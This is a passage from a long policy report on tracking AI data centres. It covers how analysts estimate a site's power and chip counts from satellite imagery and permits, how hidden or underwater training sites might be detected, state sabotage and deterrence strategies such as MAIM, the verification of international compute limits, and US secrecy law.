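An image of one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the same building specifies 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

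Chips come next:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

When Epoch has no data sheet for a server, it assumes that total IT power is 1.74 times the power of the AI chips alone, to account for processors, memory, networking and other equipment around each chip. At that ratio, 100 MW of IT power would support about 57,000 one-kilowatt chips. Nobody can see the chips from above, so Epoch generally infers their type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

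A mistake about the chips can matter more than a mistake about the power. Epoch credits Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It credits Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Part of the difference comes from Epoch's assumption that about a quarter of Horinger's racks are empty, and most of the rest comes from Huawei's less efficient chips. An analyst who applied the Colossus 2 ratio to Horinger would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 2.5.

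### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch calculates that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is therefore usually between 71 and 140 MW. These estimates are far more precise than outside estimates of a model's training compute, which may be wrong by a factor of 30.

The evidence for that accuracy is decent but thin. Epoch has obtained the actual cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were almost exact in both. In other cases it compared its cooling model's estimates with reference values, such as power estimates based on the number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of those values. But the model's errors were larger at first, and Epoch tuned it partly on those same reference values. Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor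 of two either way, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment.

Combining sources helps in estimating a site's power. For Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch had six sources, including direct reports of power capacity and its own cooling and chip models. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. In an early estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch caught the mistake because the total was implausible, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

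Forecasts are less reliable than measurements because plans change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. By December, the database's figure was about a fifth lower.

Company statements can be less accurate. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, an image published by Epoch showed cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists found a similar gap at a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed parts of the foundations still missing, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures",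 but anyone relying on the announcement would have misjudged the schedule by months.

A finished building may also be idle. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data hall that was due to start up in October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were all in place but uniformly cold in thermal images, so the hall was not yet running. SynMax sells such surveys, but in this case the photographs support its conclusion well. Thermal satellites could make some of the same observations without entering a country's airspace. SatVu's commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

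### Coverage, and what is known about China

The database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put that share at 44 per cent in September 2026, across 86 sites. On 3 December 2026 Epoch's estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide because Epoch has to estimate the world total from chip sales.

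The half that Epoch's data does not cover is mostly missing for reasons other than secrecy. Epoch gives priority to large sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share, and that some are too obscure to appear in any news report or existing database.

China is the biggest gap. Only three of the 86 sites in the September version were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses the data, attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to how much China has built. The general location of much Chinese capacity is known. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes hubs that Chinese authorities have promoted for more than a decade, including Horinger and the Gui'an New Area in Guizhou, where Tencent, Huawei and Apple opened data centres. Outsiders mostly lack the kind of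 detail that permits provide for American sites.

Analysts can still learn a lot from satellite images and public records, as Huawei's Horinger campus shows. Work began there in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to trace the campus building by building. Its analysts judge from the cooling equipment that two of the three zones are for AI. To tell whether a building is running, they look for coloured smears on the cooling fans. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a smear. They also noted water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and a crane that suggested one building was unfinished. For another building, they used a local government notice that its owner had filed for completion.

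*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents, including Huawei's own, to estimate the campus's capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. It describes the campus as one of China's largest by AI computing capacity, with about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also tracks a second site, partly by watching for the installation of chillers, and its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* entry lists the site at 221 MW of IT power.

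### What counts as a hidden site

Whether a site is hidden depends on the observer. The local electricity company may know about a data centre that Epoch has never heard of. For national security purposes, a site is hidden if it has enough AI chips for a significant training run and a rival state does not know that it does. Such a site can be an ordinary building that nobody has thought to look at, without a tunnel or camouflage.

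How easily a training site can be found depends largely on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the signs of a data centre fade as it shrinks. The table combines its findings with the amount of training a site of each size could do in 100 days, at the rate used earlier for a 10 MW site.

| Size | What is visible from above | Similar users in electricity records | Training compute in 100 days |
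|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large chiller plant, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Several hundred other data centres or more, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, supermarkets, cold stores | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
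| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | Air-conditioning of a kind found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of medium-sized businesses | 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most 10 MW sites if the operator is not trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Electricity records show a 10 MW load but not its purpose, and a foreign state would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get the records. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the airspace. Noise and vibration sensors have to be near the building, so they can confirm a suspected site but are little help in finding one.

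The 10 MW threshold is based on a single test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four below 10 MW, but four is a small number, and the largest of them was 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may well do better by combining better images with other sources.

They might also do worse, because finding a data centre in a country is harder than recognising one in a sample. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even sites of 50 to 100 MW from images alone, without some idea of where to look. Epoch's examples of discovery are consistent with this, since they begin with a tip or a neighbouring site. So 10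 MW is better understood as the size at which a photograph can support a suspicion, since a search could still miss a site that large.

Important training runs have already fallen below the detection threshold. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 drew only about 3 MW by the estimate given earlier, and a satellite analyst with no other information would probably have missed it. Better training methods make such small runs more common. Based on the compute Magic reported, 100 H100-equivalents could have trained its model in about seven weeks. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy even a 10 MW site for most of a year.

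Counting chips avoids the problem of small buildings, since every chip comes from one of a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips without a known owner. A hidden cluster could then have up to about a million chips, which is not very reassuring, since Colossus 2 has about a million H100-equivalents. Counting chips also doesn't show what the known owners do with theirs.

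### Underground and underwater

Deliberate concealment increases the size of site that could go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

An underground data centre would have no roof to photograph, but it would still need a lot of electricity and a way to get rid of heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, considered infrared imaging particularly promising for this reason, but listed underground sites and disguised cooling among the ways to defeat it. The power might not come from the grid, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. It also warns that methods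 for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from anything else underground.

Suppliers may have information about training sites that satellite images don't show. A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal undeclared sites. It predicts that inspectors would struggle with centres that are underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded.

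Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined the underwater case in detail. Companies have already put small numbers of computers on the seabed. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, in a sealed 240 kW capsule with no GPUs. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, or 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each. A capsule of that capacity would be larger than any fully submerged one that Teague and colleagues could verify.

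Power and cooling would be manageable, because submarine cables already carry gigawatts and seawater is cold. Repairs are the main obstacle. Fewer than one per cent of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but large training clusters also have faults, such as bad optical links, that technicians fix by hand. While training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but this would take a great deal of money and time.

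A running underwater cluster would be hard to detect. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most open coastal waters it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation, so a thermal satellite would probably not detect it except in shallow, calm water. Optical and radar satellites cannot detect objects as deep as today's underwater centres. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor might pick up the sound from 5 to 20 kilometres away. At that range, the sensor would usually be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so someone would still have to inspect the source.

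Building an underwater data centre would be much more conspicuous than operating one. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables required. Satellites can follow those ships, as well as the few shipyards able to build pressure vessels. Maintenance vessels would also have to keep returning to the same spot. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater centres a less likely hiding place than underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Those are easier to build and repair unnoticed, though they may be easier to detect afterwards.

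The building phase is generally the best time to find a large site on land too. Among the sites Epoch tracked for its 2025 launch, construction took 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1 GW. But an analyst needs a reason to look. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that would have suggested AI.

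### One run in several places

The definition is also harder to apply when a developer splits a training run between sites, because outsiders cannot tell which buildings are being used to train the same model, even if every building is on Epoch's map. Epoch's method of counting does not resolve this, because it treats buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within about 10 kilometres, whether or not a network connects them.

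Such runs are becoming more plausible. Training across several buildings and campuses is a growing focus for the industry, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, which cites Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio. But distance makes this harder, because the chips have to exchange results throughout the run. SpaceX, which now owns Colossus, had trouble with delays when it tried to link the site to Colossus 2 and 3, more than 10 miles away, according to Rallies' *SpaceX Leases Memphis Data Center to Anthropic, Secures Google AI Contracts*, an item from an investor news service. The item also lists ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations as causes, so distance may not have been the main problem.

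Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the traffic typical of training normally stays on a data centre's internal network, where outsiders cannot observe it. A run split between towns would have to send some of that traffic over outside cables. Splitting a run could make each site less noticeable but the whole project easier to detect, at least for an agency that can monitor the cables. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication to make small, scattered facilities more useful. Those methods would also reduce the traffic between sites, making it a weaker clue.

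### A known building and an unknown project

The simplest way to hide a project may be to rent space in a publicly known building. The site would not count as hidden under the definition above. Its coordinates, power and likely chips are public, and only the tenant and the work are unknown.

A building's appearance may not show who is using it, as Colossus, now called Colossus 1, illustrates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists the site at 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic, a rival frontier developer, use all of this capacity, which did not require any visible change to the building. Outsiders know about the agreement because the companies announced it, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports. Without that announcement, an analyst who assumed the owner was the user would have credited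 the whole site to the wrong developer.

Epoch often cannot identify who uses a site. It notes that cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon rent capacity to developers like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the arrangement at a given site is often secret. At Google's Omaha site, the estimate of one building's cooling capacity closely matched the permit, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* still labels Google DeepMind's use of the site "speculative". Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's documents that much of the Horinger campus has servers designed for training and running large models, and they think the campus probably serves many different customers.

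A single campus can mix AI with unrelated work. According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's sites around Columbus have more than 1 GW of computing capacity, of which about 500 MW is for AI. Epoch's figures are also for capacity, and average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of that. Wasil and colleagues treat detecting unauthorised data centres and detecting unauthorised training runs as separate problems, and satellite images help mainly with detecting data centres.

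Identifying the tenant takes other evidence, such as contracts, payments, leaked documents or information from people who work there. The CIA had a similar difficulty with the atomic site at Nizhnyaya Tura. A rented AI project is even harder to trace, because the tenant can move to another building when a contract ends.

Governments may not know who is training models even on their own territory. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent them from cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds no public figure for how much they use, and its author is not aware of providers giving one to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses this capacity unless providers have to identify their customers. Without such a rule, US officials could know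 where every data centre in the country is and still not know whether a Chinese developer was training a model in one of them.

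## What a state could do with a known site: sabotage, deterrence and verification

A state that has located a rival's training site can attack it, threaten to attack it, or inspect it under an agreement. The owner would want to hide the site from an attacker. But deterrence requires each side to see what the other is building, and an agreement to limit training requires both to declare their sites and account for how they use them.

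### Attacks on data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. A third data centre, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, by debris according to RUSI and by a nearby drone strike according to Amazon. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. One of the Emirati sites caught fire and temporarily lost power, Reuters reported in *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026). The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and customers of banks and payment companies soon noticed problems.

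*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the strikes as possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war. It adds that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. An unsigned web report, *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*, cites a statement by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. If so, the site's purpose mattered more to them than its computing capacity.

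The strikes showed that drones can put a large commercial data centre out of service, and that a state at war may treat a private company's computers as a target. They are weak evidence about training sites because none of these reports describes frontier training at the three centres. When a commercial data centre goes down, its customers notice at once because they need the service at that moment. A developer that loses a training site loses the chips there and the work done since it last saved a copy of the model. If it keeps copies elsewhere and can rent other chips, it can resume the run long before anyone rebuilds the site.

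Subtler sabotage has similar limits. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier copy if someone corrupts it. Malicious software can also destroy equipment, as the Stuxnet worm did at an Iranian uranium plant, but Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer's chips may come from several makers and be run by several operators, and staff can cut the power before the damage spreads. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them, although the essay acknowledges that the sample is small.

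A state could also attack a site indirectly, through its supply chains or local opinion. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) includes both among the ways to attack data centres that train military AI, which it compares to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Many residents already resent data centres, and a hostile state could amplify their campaigns against a site or the power and water projects it needs.

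Different methods of sabotage require different information. A missile strike requires coordinates, while an influence campaign requires little more than the name of the town. To corrupt a training run, an attacker needs access to the developer's network and some understanding of its code. Knowing the site helps with this because an intelligence agency can then work out which employees, contractors and cables to watch. Knowing the number of FLOP in a training run does not help an attacker get in, but it may help the attacker decide which of several sites is worth the risk.

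### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, argued this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in early 2025. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished, starting with covert operations, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. A state that expected this would have much less reason to pursue superintelligence.

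The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being hit first. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

For MAIM to work, each side must see the other's large projects and recognise, in time to act, when one becomes a bid for dominance. The main threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. Satellite images and power readings would help little in detecting this, because a site where AI systems design their successors has the same cooling towers and other visible equipment as one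 where they answer customers' questions.

#### Misjudged thresholds

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how observation could fail. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Sabotage would then start a needless conflict. Or they might miss a new model design that needed no unusual number of chips, and fail to act when action was needed. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials in two American administrations. Spying harder is also dangerous, because the access needed to monitor a rival's progress is much the same as the access needed to steal its methods.

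MIRI's essay argues that the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* is circular. The paper proposes that a state use the threat of sabotage to make its rival accept inspections. But the threat has to be tied to a threshold, and without inspections the state cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it. A rival can also approach the threshold in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. The essay would put the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can monitor those. A state would then have to threaten sabotage over ordinary commercial projects, and would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

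Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

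The first reply is fair, but a danger common to all races is still a danger for MAIM. The power-grid comparison is weaker. The United States is vague about how it would respond to a blackout, but it would certainly know that one had happened, whereas a state watching a rival's data centre might not know that a recursion had begun.

#### Dispersal

A project spread over many places is harder to watch and stop. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several worksites. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could move training to another facility after an attack, or train underground from the start.

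Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that burying them would be very difficult. This answer is good for today's biggest training runs but weaker for smaller sites, which are easier to hide and become more useful as methods improve.

#### Escalation

An attacker also has to consider how its victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government reserved the option of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that, the threat of Chinese sabotage would not deter them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make the situation dangerously unstable, because only the threat of missiles would be left if covert sabotage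 and cyberattacks stopped working.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then, because the defiant state must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate warns everyone else. They add that sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace it. That may be true for the project's owner, but the attacker cares a lot about being identified, and a missile is much easier to trace than a software fault.

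How much worse this is than the nuclear standoff depends on what a state stands to lose by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations in a mathematical model. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is larger than:

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of acting at all. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 12. If it has a 10 per cent chance, the prize must be worth more than 910, so both sides wait.

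The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, has no such restraint because the winner dominates the loser completely. The loser cannot retaliate and may lose everything by waiting. This conclusion depends on complete dominance, an assumption the political scientist James Fearon rejects in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation nobody could rehearse. Fearon doubts that even AGI could make a state confident of success. If he is right, a state that falls behind still has its nuclear deterrent and has much less reason to bomb a data centre, provided its leaders believe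 the deterrent would survive. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible.

### How an agreement to limit training could be checked

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. To check compliance, they have to account for each other's chips. They cannot rely on testing each other's models, because outside estimates of compute are too rough and a state might keep its best model to itself. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must confirm that the declared chips did the work their owner reported and that nobody has a significant number of undeclared chips.

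The first part requires compute accounting, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it. Each operator records what its chips have done, and inspectors verify enough entries to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that period, inspectors would have to account for at least 71 per cent of the chip time. If they assumed that a developer could reach the chips' maximum speed in an 8-bit format, they would have to account for 94 per cent. Even if inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the chip time at each of ten such sites, the remaining time would allow 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, if a developer could link the sites. Inspectors therefore need figures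 for every large site, and one undeclared site could invalidate the calculation.

#### Proving compliance without revealing the method

Developers would object to showing a rival's inspectors their code, data and weights. One proposed solution is to rerun a sample of the training. The operator saves copies of the model during training, along with the code and data used between copies. The inspectors choose a stretch at random and have it rerun in a small data centre that both sides have secured. If the result matches the saved copy, the entry in the register is probably genuine. The inspectors learn whether it matched, and the code, data and weights stay inside the building.

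Other devices would check that the register is complete. Power meters could show whether the declared jobs account for the electricity the chips used, and network taps could show whether the traffic between chips matches what those jobs should produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a secure processor attached to each chip, which would record samples of the chip's memory. The processor's enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The paper estimates that one version could be ready in less than two years and retrofitted to existing chips.

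A cruder method would make large training runs impractical without anyone examining the work. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of customers' questions and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together.

The proposals also differ in how precisely they reveal where the chips are. Inspectors who count chips and install cameras need an address. A chip could instead prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. That might reveal the region but not the building, which would make the list of declared chips less useful for choosing targets. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

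Most of these tools could not yet withstand a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states will be able to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage are available sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Even perfect accounting would enforce only the limit on compute, and better training methods would keep making the models from permitted runs more capable.

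The political difficulty may be greater than the technical one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection from Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems use much the same technology, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware.

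### Full or filtered openness in AI 2040

The AI 2040 series of July 2026 includes a transparency plan for a deal of this kind between the United States and China. The plan requires that both governments be able to see how compute is used without trusting each other. It also requires that model weights stay safe from theft by states and that the public keep access to leading models. These requirements leave open how much of the research itself to reveal.

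The plan recommends "total research transparency", under which almost all algorithms, code and experiments at frontier projects would be public, while weights and much of the training data would remain secret. Research would take place in special data centres monitored by American and Chinese auditors, where anyone could buy computing time. To make weights harder to smuggle out, the plan limits the data leaving each centre to about one megabyte a second. That limit would not be enough by itself, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in under 12 days if it took up the whole connection. Users would therefore also have to bid for the capacity, and a copy of everything that leaves would be published.

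Under "filtered transparency", researchers and chips would be inside a guarded boundary. Auditors from both countries could see what they needed, but the public would get only edited reports. Researchers would still take ideas home with them. By the plan's very rough estimates, 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness and 47 per cent under filtering. The estimate falls to 14 per cent for a stricter version that forbids researchers and auditors to leave or communicate with the outside.

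The plan favours full openness on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. If only companies and a few officials could see the research, the companies' employees would dominate the technical debate about how to regulate those companies. Shared algorithms would also give developers less reason to race, since a rival would soon have any new technique. Secret projects would get those techniques too. The plan's main answer is that the agreement would restrict the development of dangerous methods, so there would be fewer to leak.

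That answer holds only if the agreement works. A method is worth far more to a rival than a compute figure, and full openness reveals most methods. A government that worried mainly about hidden training sites would have good reason to choose filtering, even though, by the plan's estimate, filtering would keep only another fifth of the algorithms secret.

### Does being seen make a state safer?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that military planners can count a rival's missiles, but nobody can count AI in the same way. Two states may therefore disagree about which is stronger, and go to war because each expects to win. Sarah Kreps, the lead contributor to the essay collection, thinks visible evidence of progress would reduce this danger, and lists the scale of training and a site's energy use among the useful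 signs. She argues that uncertainty about each other's capabilities and intentions drew the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises between 1945 and 1962.

Disclosure makes a state safer if its rival would otherwise believe something worse. Suppose a 100 MW site mostly serves customers, but the rival's analysts believe it is training a superintelligence. Accurate figures for its training compute would remove a reason to attack, provided the rival believes them. This works best when neither side is far ahead and both disclose. Kreps acknowledges that a state that discloses alone may put itself at a disadvantage.

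Disclosing compute figures can do harm if they show that a state will soon be too far ahead to catch. A rival that believes the lead would be decisive then knows how little time it has left to act. The leader has to persuade that rival that it will not abuse its lead, and compute figures cannot do that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American policymakers could make preventive war less likely by giving rivals more confidence that the United States would not trample them.

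The other main condition is whether the state could continue its work after losing a site to an attack. If it could, it has less to fear from publishing the address. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to seek stability by making its AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja see a danger in this, because MAIM relies on each side's projects remaining vulnerable, and a rival might interpret strong protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Resilience therefore reassures a rival only if the rival does not think it needs the option of sabotage.

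A state can also disclose how much compute it uses for training without disclosing where. Withholding the locations does little to protect its largest sites, which are usually publicly known already, but it could help protect a smaller one that nobody has noticed. Even then, a total lower than a rival had assumed could both reassure and alarm the rival, because it would mean that the leader's training run was smaller than feared but that its methods were better than the rival had thought.

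## What a state secret is in law, and what governments already require

A developer can choose to withhold its compute figures or the address of a site, but a government would need legal power to stop the developer from publishing them. In the United States that power is limited, because the main secrecy rules cover only the government's own information.

### Trade secrets, classified information and Restricted Data

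An owner creates a trade secret by keeping information secret, and needs no official's approval. Under US federal law, a company can sue people who get its secret by theft, bribery or breach of confidence, and prosecutors can seek up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. But the law expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. Researchers have estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and from its answers to questions about rare facts. These estimates therefore involved no theft of a trade secret, although a provider's terms of service might forbid some of the tests. The owner may also publish the information, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

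Information becomes classified when an official designates it. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets the current rules, lets the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do. These rules mainly bind government employees, contractors and other people who accept access on the government's terms. Anyone who breaks them can lose their clearance and job. Prison sentences mostly come from the Espionage Act of 1917, which is older than the classification system and protects information "relating to the national defense" whether or not it is classified.

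Quist's *Introduction to Classification* gives presidential authority and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as the two bases for classifying information in the United States. The act defines Restricted Data by subject, as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has released it. Such information is "born classified", or secret from the moment it is created, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design without government help could not legally share it.

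| | Who imposes the secrecy | Whom it binds | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The owner | People who owe the owner confidence or get the information improperly | 10 years, or 15 if the aim is to benefit a foreign government |
| Classified information | The president and authorised officials | Mainly officials, contractors and others with approved access | Usually 10 years; life, or in some cases death, for passing defence information to a foreign government |
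| Restricted Data | Congress | Anyone | 10 years, or life if the aim is to injure the United States or help a foreign state |

### Secrets that others can discover

Arvin Quist was a classification officer at the Oak Ridge site where the United States once enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (1993) is a handbook for people who decide what to classify. Its chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* divides secrets into those two types.

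A subjective secret is something a government has decided, such as the time and place of an invasion. It fits in a few words and anyone can understand it, which makes it easy to steal. An adversary cannot work it out on its own. The government can change the plan if it leaks, and the secret expires when the invasion begins.

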